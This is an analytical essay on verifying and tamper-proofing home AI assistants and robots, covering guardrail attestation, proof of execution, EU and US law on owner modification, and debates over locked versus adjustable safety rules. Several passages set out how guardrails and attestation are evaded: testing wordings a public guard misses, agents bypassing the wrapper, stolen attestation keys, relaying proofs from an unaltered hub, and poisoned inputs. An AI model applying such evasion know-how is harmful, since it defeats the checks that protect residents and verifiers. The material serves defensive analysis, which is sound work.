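In their design, the operator first loads a wrapper program into a trusted execution environment. The wrapper's code is public and includes the guard. The hardware measures it, and only then does the operator load his private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. Every request, answer and use of a tool has to pass through the wrapper. When someone wants a proof, the hardware signs the measurement of the wrapper together with a hash of the question and the answer:

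proof = Sign(platform's key, measurement of wrapper, hash(question, answer))

The user computes the measurement from the public code, hashes the conversation, and compares both with the proof. A match shows that the published guard handled the answer, without revealing the agent's instructions.

Jin and colleagues tested the design on an OpenClaw agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran on a rented Amazon server. In their demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and attaches a proof.

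They also simulated three kinds of tampering, changing a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. The mathematics predicts this result, so the trials mainly confirm that the program works as designed. None of the trials involved an attack on the protected hardware.

The protection slowed everything down by 25 to 38%:

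| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking content with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answering a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Checking facts with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Answering a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing a proof took about 100 milliseconds more, and checking one took 5. The server cost rose much more, because the whole guard program and its operating system had to fit in protected memory, which required a larger server. That server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a basic one that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, this is about $138 instead of $7.50, or 18.5 times as much.

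The usefulness of the proof depends on the guard's accuracy. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54, meaning it caught 54% of unsafe messages, and a precision of 0.59, meaning 59% of its alarms were correct. In a test with 100 unsafe messages, it would miss 46 and raise about 38 false alarms. A user could therefore have valid proof that the guard ran on a message it wrongly passed. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

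An operator who wants to deceive people can also test wordings in private until he finds some that the guard misses, since its code is public. His agent might bypass the guard if it can run commands inside the protected area. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text that can't run as a program, but much of OpenClaw's appeal is that it can run commands. The proofs in their demonstration covered the agent's answer but not the question, so an operator could present a genuine "yes, that's safe" as the reply to a different question.

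The design would have a more basic weakness in the man's flat, because the family's rule about strangers would be among the agent's private instructions, which the hardware doesn't measure. The man could delete the rule, and every proof would still be valid. To prevent this, a maker would have to move the rule into the public wrapper, where it would apply to every customer.

The test also took place in a cloud, where the operator rents hardware that Amazon holds. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. In a home, the person who might want a false proof has the processor himself. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of controlling AI while it is in use and finds that fifteen already have a commercial basis. But he concludes that this readiness holds only if the operator cooperates, and says a dishonest operator might subvert attestation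 or lie about which model is running. His ratings rest on evidence from large commercial providers, and he treats AI on people's own hardware as a gap in their coverage. The man runs the system, uses it and may retrain it, so he has the opportunities of three of Ansari's possible adversaries.

### Installed software and executed software

Suppose a camera by the front door sends the lock a message saying whether it has detected a known face. Attestation can show that the right recognition program is installed on the camera, but not that the program produced the message "known face". Other software on the camera could have sent it without checking a face. More generally, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) write in *VECODI* that attestation gives "no guarantee over what the device subsequently computes".

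A proof of execution covers the computation as well. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and names the program the device should run. A protected part of the chip starts that program from the beginning and lets nothing interrupt it. The program reads the camera directly, runs the recognition model and returns a result. The protected part signs a statement linking the program, model, challenge and result only after the program has finished. Stopping the program halfway therefore yields no proof, and the proof no longer matches if someone changes the result afterwards.

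Kiri and colleagues built this for very small devices. Their test board had 64 KB of protected memory, too little even for their 76 KB image model. They left the model and its program in ordinary memory and had the protected part of the chip block access to both whenever the program wasn't running. This left 1,523 lines of code that everyone has to trust, compared with 34,865 if the whole recognition program had run in the protected part.

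Recognising an image took 1.16 seconds. The protection added less than a millisecond, and the signature added 0.23 seconds. The researchers also tried three attacks, each only once: replaying an old request, exceeding the permitted number of runs, and forging the link between a request and its model. The chip blocked all three.

A proof like this would suit the door camera or the short rule checker that approves commands for the lock. The assistant's language model is too large, at more than 50,000 times the size of the image model even after compression. The proof also wouldn't suit the robot's motor controller, because the chip does nothing else while the program runs, and an arm left unresponsive for more than a second could hurt someone.

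The design also requires the model's provider to sign a permission stating who may use the model and how many times. When the family sells the camera, the buyer needs a new permission, which the provider can't issue if it has closed.

### When a valid proof misleads

Every proof depends on the attestation key staying inside the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, in which they extracted attestation keys from fully updated server processors. They needed less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machine. Anyone with such a key can produce proofs for altered software, and the proofs will pass every check.

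Those were processors for data centres, and a home hub contains different chips. But the hard part of such an attack in a data centre is getting physical access, which every owner of a second-hand hub has. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the chip from their claims, and they cite a 2023 study of how to defeat the protections against them on chips with the same kind of TEE.

How well a Matter device protects its key depends on its maker. Losty and Mandalari point out that the standard doesn't prescribe any particular form of secure storage. The Matter Handbook advises makers to keep the key in a secure part of the chip "where possible". *Matter Device Attestation*, guidance from the chip company Silicon Labs, explains that some makers generate keys outside the device and must then destroy every outside copy. If a copy survives, a thief could steal the key without opening the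 device.

Any number of altered assistants can use one stolen key to send valid proofs. If 500 of them do, the lock on one front door cannot detect it, but a bank could see the same certificate in 500 flats and report it. Since version 1.4.2, Matter has had standard lists of revoked certificates, which a commissioner can use to warn the user or block the device. According to the Matter Handbook, version 1.6 lets makers split these lists into smaller parts because the number of certified devices keeps growing.

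Revocation can also harm a buyer who did nothing wrong. Suppose the seller of a used hub had extracted its key and published it. The Alliance's members would be right to reject the hub's certificate, but the buyer couldn't add the hub to his home, even if he reinstalled all its software. He would need a new key and certificate from the maker, and the hub might not be able to accept them.

The man can also leave the key where it is and buy a second hub of the same model, which he keeps unaltered in a cupboard. When the lock sends a nonce, the altered hub passes it to the unaltered one, which measures its own genuine software and signs. The altered hub then returns this answer to the lock with its own command. The signature, nonce and measurement are all correct, but the measurement is of the software on the hub in the cupboard, not the hub that sent the command.

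To prevent this, the lock can accept proofs only from the hub it was paired with. That is enough if the altered hub is new to the lock, but not if the man pairs the unaltered one first. The proof also has to be tied to the connection that carries the command. According to the Matter Handbook, Matter does something similar during set-up. The device signs a value derived from its encrypted session with the commissioner, so nobody can reuse a signature from another session. If the hub in the cupboard signs a value from its own session, the lock can tell that the proof doesn't belong to the session that carried the command.

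The man's easiest method is to leave all the approved software in place and give it false information or bad instructions, for example by adding a stranger to the list of known visitors. He needs no stolen key or second hub, because the hub still runs exactly what the maker shipped and sends the lock a truthful proof. Outsiders can also do this by altering inputs so that a model misreads them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that such attacks made up about a third of the published attacks on models that run on people's devices, and that none of the defence papers in their review dealt with them.

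Attestation could help a little here if the approved software also reported when someone last changed the visitor list or the household's rules. If the last change was made that morning, a bank could ask for confirmation in its own app before releasing a large payment. A landlord's street door could stay locked for visitors added within the past hour. Neither check would require details of the change, but both would inconvenience an owner who had just added a legitimate visitor, such as his mother.

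### What a proof reveals about the household

A proof also lets the verifier identify the device, because each Matter certificate is unique and may never expire. In Matter, only the commissioner needs to see the certificate, during set-up. If banks, shops and locks all became verifiers, they would all hold the same certificate and could use it to combine their records. The certificate would also stay the same after the sale. A grocer that had stored it with the family's orders would recognise the hub when the man connected it, and could link his address to theirs.

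The measurement also reveals the software version, and therefore any known flaws in it, so a dishonest shop could look for customers whose hubs are out of date. Reporting the switches for household rules would be worse, because "don't open while a child is alone: on" would reveal to every verifier that a child lives there. A verifier should receive only the information its decision requires, so the hub might report that switch to the lock but not to the grocer.

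A maker could reduce the tracking by checking the permanent certificate once and then issuing the hub a different temporary certificate for each service. The maker would still know which hub had which certificate. Direct anonymous attestation, which cryptographers introduced in 2004, lets a hub prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine hubs without showing anyone, including the maker, which one it is.

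Complete anonymity would also protect thieves, because a bank could no longer notice 500 flats using one stolen key. As a compromise, the hub could use a separate, fixed pseudonym for each service. The bank would then see one pseudonym in 500 places, but the bank and the grocer couldn't match their records. Resetting a used hub would also have to create a new secret, or the grocer would still recognise the hub after the sale.

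Some designs keep the content of a proof private. In Kiri and colleagues' design, the verifier receives the result and evidence that the right program produced it, but not the camera's picture. Jin and colleagues hide the agent's instructions from the user but don't try to hide the conversation from the operator. If the man's niece checked such a proof on her phone, she could confirm which guard had handled the assistant's answer, but her uncle could still read everything she had said to the assistant.

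## Who may change the rules: the law and the dispute over owner control

Attestation can show a bank that the man has changed his assistant, but not whether he had the right to. In Europe, that right depends partly on whether he changed a speaker's software or the limits on a robot's arm. In the United States, it depends largely on copyright law.

### Changes "not authorised by the user"

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most products that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act lists smart-home assistants, smart door locks and internet-connected talking toys as "important" products, which go through stricter checks before sale.

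Where the risks warrant it, a product must protect its data, commands, programs and configuration against any change "not authorised by the user". The couple were the users of the family's assistant before the sale, and the man is the user now. The maker therefore has to stop a burglar, a hacker or the couple from rewriting the rules, but the man can authorise his own changes. The requirement does not specify whose authorisation counts when people who share an assistant disagree.

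Other requirements in the same list also give the user control. The product must install security updates automatically by default and record changes to its data and functions, but the user must be able to turn off both. The man could therefore switch off the record of his changes and refuse an update that would restore the old rules.

None of this obliges the maker to let him change anything. A maker who blocks every change, authorised or not, still meets the requirement.

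### A stricter rule for machines

A robot's arm may come under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed, and must keep evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not.

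The Machinery Regulation also restricts what the person using the machine may change. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and the control system must prevent operators from changing settings or rules if this could create a hazard. "Operator" includes anyone who adjusts, maintains or repairs the machine. The man's permission makes a change to the rule about strangers authorised under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it makes no difference under the Machinery Regulation if the change would raise the arm's speed to a dangerous level.

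It is unclear whether this stricter rule covers home robots. The European Union exempted household appliances already covered by its rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A regulator might treat a humanoid that irons shirts as a household appliance, like a robot vacuum, or as something closer to an industrial robot. If it counts as an appliance, the speed limit for its arm depends on more general safety rules.

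Makers also lack a finished technical standard. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), which is meant to explain how to protect machines against corruption, was still a draft in 2026. If a guard model keeps learning after the sale and performs a safety function in a machine, the maker must have an independent body assess it.

### When an owner becomes a manufacturer

Someone who changes a product can take on its maker's legal duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, this requires a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* explains that the test is the change's effect on risk, not its size, so even deleting one line can be substantial.

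It is debatable whether deleting the rule about strangers counts. The man could call the rule a household preference unrelated to cybersecurity. A regulator could reply that an assistant which opens the door to anyone who asks no longer protects against unauthorised access. Disabling verified boot would more clearly count.

A private person who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if he then supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. His duties cover the part he altered, or the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

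The European Commission's guidance on these terms dates from 27 July 2026 and isn't binding. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the guidance as adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu reports that formal adoption has to wait for all the language versions. Every assistant now in people's homes predates the law's start date, and Orrick says that someone who substantially modifies such a product need not bring the whole product up to the new requirements.

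Free software is another gap. The European Union doesn't count open-source software as commercial if its makers earn nothing from it. Someone who publishes an open-source model with weakened refusals, and earns nothing from it, could affect thousands of homes yet have fewer duties than a shop that sells one altered hub.

The Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly. A change qualifies only if the maker did not plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. A person who makes such a change can become the manufacturer without selling anything, but the regulation exempts non-professional users who alter their own machines for their own use.

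The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* (July 2026 version), anyone who substantially modifies such a system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out a high-risk use.

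A home speaker will rarely be high-risk, and a private owner is probably outside the rule anyway. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an unofficial copy from before the amendments, gives a definition of "deployer" that leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But the rule also covers any "other third-party" without that exception, so the owner's position isn't completely certain.

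There is still time to clarify the law. The AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### Who pays for an injury

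The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive governs compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part their change didn't affect.

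Suppose the man removes the arm's speed limit and the arm injures his niece. He isn't a manufacturer under the directive, so she would have to sue him under national law, usually by showing that he was negligent. She could also sue the maker, which would reply that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Her best answer is that the robot was never safe enough for a home, because any owner could remove its speed limit.

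If a court agrees, the maker can't use the man's part in the injury to reduce what it owes her. It may be able to recover some of the money from him, but he may have none. Makers therefore have a financial reason to lock the arm's limits even where no law requires it.

### Copyright and repair in the United States

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to an owner who breaks the lock on his own speaker. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and since 2018 one has covered voice assistants. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

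An owner may break the lock to let the device run lawfully obtained programs or to remove software from it. The exemption covers devices installed in a home or office and controlled mainly by voice. It therefore seems to cover removing a guard program from a speaker, though it was written with apps in mind. A robot with an arm fits the exemption less well. A separate exemption for consumer devices covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair, which wouldn't include removing a working speed limit.

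These exemptions permit the owner to break a lock but don't require the maker to help him. They also leave in place a separate ban on selling tools and services for breaking locks, so a person with the legal right to open a speaker may find nobody who can legally sell him what he needs. Neither this ban nor the ban on breaking locks matters for an instruction file like OpenClaw's, because editing an unprotected text file doesn't break a lock.

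Several states, including New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon and Colorado, have passed repair laws. California's requires makers to supply parts, tools and manuals for seven years after they stop making a product with a wholesale price of $100 or more. Such laws help owners repair a device but don't give them a right to change what it was designed to do.

Oregon's law is the most relevant to tampering because it restricts "parts pairing", the use of software to reject a working replacement part that the maker hasn't approved. If the law applies to home robots, a maker could have trouble defending a robot that rejects every unfamiliar motor board, even if the purpose is to stop owners from bypassing the guard.

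### Three people under these laws

Suppose the man alters his assistant for his own use, a shop alters used assistants and sells them, and a woman buys one from the shop without knowing it was altered. The table assumes that all the EU rules already apply.

| Law | The man | The shop | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duties | Manufacturer's duties if the change is substantial | No duties |
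| Machinery Regulation, if it covers the robot | Exempt | Manufacturer's duties if the change is substantial | No duties |
| AI Act | Probably none | Provider's duties if the system is high-risk | Probably none |
| Product Liability Directive | Not liable as a manufacturer | Liable without proof of carelessness if the change is substantial | Can claim against the shop if injured |
| US copyright law | May unlock a voice assistant to run or remove programs | May not sell unlocking tools or services | Has broken no lock |

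The woman is fairly well protected because she bought from a business. If she had bought the assistant from the man through an advertisement, he would not count as a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act or the Product Liability Directive, since a single private sale isn't a commercial activity. The exemption in the Machinery Regulation covers changes he made for his own use, but it is unclear what happens when he later sells the machine. She would have to rely on ordinary sales law and prove that he knew about the change and hid it.

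Private sales are common in this market. Giese and Noubir found their speakers on eBay and at flea markets, where a buyer may never learn the seller's real name.

Before paying, the buyer of a robot covered by the Machinery Regulation could at least check which safety software is installed. The robot must also log any safety software uploaded after the sale and keep each record for five years, but only so that authorities can check compliance. An injured person may need a court order to see such evidence, and the Product Liability Directive allows such an order once the claim is plausible.

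### The case for locking the rules

The man can accept a risk for himself, but his niece, his lodger and his home carer never agreed to his new rules and may not know about them. This is the main reason to stop owners from changing some rules. Societies already limit what people may do with their own property for the same reason. For example, a car owner may not remove the brakes and drive on a public road.

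In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller add an argument from self-interest. They compare two ways of deciding whom a self-driving car should protect when it can't avoid a crash. Each owner chooses under a "personal ethics setting", while a "mandatory ethics setting" makes every car follow the same rule and minimise total harm. They argue that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

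An invented case shows how this works. A car must either sacrifice its one passenger or hit two pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the three people. An impartial car sacrifices the passenger, and a selfish car hits the pedestrians. Your chance of dying is:

| Your own car | Other people's cars are impartial | Other people's cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1/3 | 1 |
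| Selfish | 0 | 2/3 |

Whatever other people choose, the selfish setting lowers your risk by a third. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 2/3, compared with 1/3 if everyone chooses the impartial setting. People therefore have a selfish reason to accept a mandatory setting, provided it binds everyone else too.

The argument works because anyone can be a passenger one day and a pedestrian the next. Some home systems have the same structure. If every resident of a block of flats lets an assistant open the street door to anyone who rings, each saves a little trouble, but all of them end up with strangers on the stairs. Inside the man's flat, however, his niece bears the risk of his new rules, while he bears little risk from hers. A mandatory rule therefore doesn't benefit them both and has to be justified by her right not to be harmed.

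A mandatory setting can also discourage people from buying the safer machine. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports that 76% of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers, and they were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to sacrifice them for the greater good. A household that dislikes a locked assistant can install a free agent without locks instead.

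### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (2017), by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, proposes the opposite. A self-driving car would have a control that passengers can turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The passengers would choose the setting and could be held accountable for it, while the manufacturer would make sure that the car follows it.

In a simplified version, the car chooses the action with the lowest score:

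score = w × expected deaths among passengers + (1 − w) × expected deaths among others

The knob sets w, the weight given to passenger deaths, while deaths outside the car are weighted by 1 − w. The car takes the action with the lower score. In one example, swerving would cause 0.6 expected deaths among passengers and none outside, and staying on course would cause 0.8 outside and none inside. At the impartial setting, w = 0.5, swerving scores 0.30 and staying on course 0.40, so the car swerves. If a passenger turns the knob to 0.7, the scores become 0.42 and 0.24, and the car stays on course and hits the pedestrians. The choice changes at about 0.57, so a small turn of the knob near there can affect who dies.

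Adjustable ethics is easier to defend in a care robot. Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister have proposed robots that, while running, adjust how they balance a patient's values. One patient may want the robot to watch her closely in case she falls, while another may want privacy in the bathroom despite a greater risk that a fall would go unnoticed. A maker who locked in either choice would be wrong about many patients, and the patient who chooses also bears most of the consequences.

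Winfield advised against adjustable settings because someone could move them outside acceptable limits. Supporters of adjustable settings can reply that the law could limit the range. A car might allow every setting from altruistic to impartial but nothing more selfish, and a care robot might let the patient choose privacy but still call for help after a fall.

A second-hand robot may also keep the settings its previous patient chose. If it still follows that patient's wish for privacy, the new patient may fall and lie on the floor for hours without having accepted that risk. These settings should return to a cautious default at every sale, and the patient should control them, even if a son or daughter paid for the robot.

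### The case for the owner

In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected to hardware that enforces other people's rules. He called it "treacherous computing" instead of the computer industry's term, "trusted computing". He argued that if a machine has secret keys its owner can't reach, the companies that hold those keys will control it, and they could stop the owner from opening his own documents or running programs they dislike.

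Defenders of locks can reply that Stallman had film studios and software companies in mind. A speaker that disobeys its owner to protect a nine-year-old serves someone with a much better claim. But the maker can use the same key to protect a child or a company's interests, and the owner can't control which. Many of the defences in the research that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed protect intellectual property, which supports Stallman's suspicion. Locks also preserve makers' mistakes, such as the shared password that Yarbo's updates kept restoring.

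Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override" in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He accepted that attestation can help an owner detect an intruder's changes, but worried that companies would use it against the owner, for instance to reject customers who use a rival's browser. The override would let an owner who is physically at the machine make it produce an attestation of her choice, even one that didn't match the software she was running. An intruder on the internet couldn't do this, so she would still learn about his changes.

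The override would restore competition, because a website could no longer force anyone to use a particular program. In the man's flat, however, it would make attestation useless. Attestation is meant to show the lock whether he deleted the rule about strangers, but he could make the hub report that he hadn't. A seller could also use the override to make an altered hub look genuine to a buyer. Schoen's proposal suits a computer that mainly affects its owner, but it suits an assistant with a lock and a robot arm less well, because that assistant also affects other people.

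Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, or GPLv3, protects owners without letting them misreport their software. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman also founded, published it in 2007. It was partly a response to the TiVo video recorder, which used free software but would not run versions its owners had modified. A company that sells a household product containing GPLv3 software must generally give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version, including any keys. The rule doesn't apply if nobody, including the company, can install modified software on the product.

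GPLv3 doesn't require the company to support or update software that an owner has modified. It also lets a network refuse a device if the modification seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules. The man could install his own version, but he couldn't insist that every service treat it like the original.

GPLv3 binds only companies that choose software under it. The Linux kernel is still under version 2, which has no equivalent rule on installation keys. A robot maker can also write its guard from scratch or use a different licence. GPLv3 therefore gives owners rights over some programs in a home robot, but probably not over the ones that enforce its ethical rules.

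Phones are a precedent for letting owners change their software while letting services refuse it. Google's Play Integrity service lets an Android app check whether a phone runs a system that Google has certified. Some apps, including banking apps, stop working if the phone fails this check. This shuts out users of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android with its own verified boot.

GrapheneOS's developers object that Play Integrity measures Google's approval more than security. An up-to-date GrapheneOS phone passes the "basic" level, which doesn't require Google's certification, but fails the "device" level, which a certified phone can pass even if it has missed years of updates. The developers recommend Android's hardware attestation instead. It can identify GrapheneOS by its signing key, which a bank can add to the list it accepts.

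Banks can fairly reply that they can't examine every system volunteers produce, and that they may have to cover the loss if they accept a bad one. Google's certificate saves them that work. But if all banks, grocers and lock makers rely on it, one company decides which home assistants are usable, even though the law lets owners install others.

### How many owners would do it

The importance of this dispute depends partly on how often people tamper with home AI, and nobody has good figures for that. Diesel pickup trucks are a useful comparison, because US law requires emissions controls on them and bans their removal. In November 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that these controls had been removed from more than 550,000 trucks over about a decade, or about 15% of the trucks originally certified with them. The figure is approximate because the agency based it on evidence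 from its enforcement cases.

If 15% of home assistants had altered safety rules, a carer who visits ten homes with assistants would probably meet at least one:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

At a rate of 1%, her chance would be about 10%. The calculation assumes that the homes are independent of one another.

The truck's owner benefits from the change, while other people breathe the exhaust. Likewise, the man would gain convenience by removing a rule that mainly protects his visitors. In both cases, a later buyer may not know what an earlier owner did.

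The incentives and the effort differ, though. Removing emissions controls can give a truck more power and save its owner thousands of dollars in repairs, whereas deleting a rule about strangers saves a few seconds at the door, so most people might never bother. But the truck's owner needs a special kit or a willing mechanic, and the owner of a self-run agent needs only a text editor. The share of altered systems could therefore be far below 15% for locked speakers and far above it for agents with editable files.

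The trucks are better evidence on whether a ban is enough. Hundreds of thousands of owners had the controls removed even though it was illegal, so a ban on private tampering would probably not be enough for home AI either. The agency has often pursued the companies that make and sell the kits, which is more practical than inspecting every truck.

Irritating safeguards can also lose public support. Because of US rules, most 1974 cars had a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Many drivers disabled it, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974. The device protected the drivers themselves, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would treat a safeguard for others, but a home assistant that constantly asks for confirmation could provoke the same response.

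### Freedom to change, without a false label

A middle position lets owners change the rules but prevents the device from reporting itself as unaltered afterwards. Android's owner-key state already works roughly this way on phones. The Machinery Regulation partly reflects the same idea by requiring machines to record both legitimate and illegitimate changes.

This would let the man delete the rule about strangers and keep using his assistant. The front door lock would receive a truthful report and could stop accepting remote commands to open, and the bank could require confirmation in its own app.

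This position rules out Schoen's override, because the owner could no longer choose what the attestation reports. It answers part of Stallman's objection, since the owner controls what his machine does, though not what it reports to others about its software. Stallman's supporters can point to Play Integrity and reply that this freedom is worth little if every service refuses altered devices. To prevent that, lawmakers could require important services to publish their requirements for devices and accept any software that meets them, whoever signed it.

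Honest labelling isn't enough for every rule. The man's nine-year-old niece won't run an attestation check before walking past the robot, and a warning light would mean little to her. Limits on the arm's speed and force should therefore stay locked even to the owner, because a mistake could injure someone before anyone had read the label. A maker who keeps that lock should have to repair its faults and arrange for someone else to do so if the company closes, or owners will be left in the same position as Moxie's owners. The owner can still control preferences such as tone of voice, private rooms or a spending limit on his own money without any label.

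The rule about strangers falls between these cases because it protects other people but depends on who lives in the flat. The man should be able to change it, and a label lets the street door and the landlord respond. The label should survive a factory reset until the hub runs approved software again, so that a later buyer can see it.

If a system were labelled only as "altered", services couldn't distinguish the man who deletes a safeguard from a parent who installs a more careful model. They could if an independent body tested alternative software and signed the versions that kept the necessary protections. The parent's assistant could then open the door again, but someone would have to pay for the tests, and the volunteers who write such software usually can't afford to.
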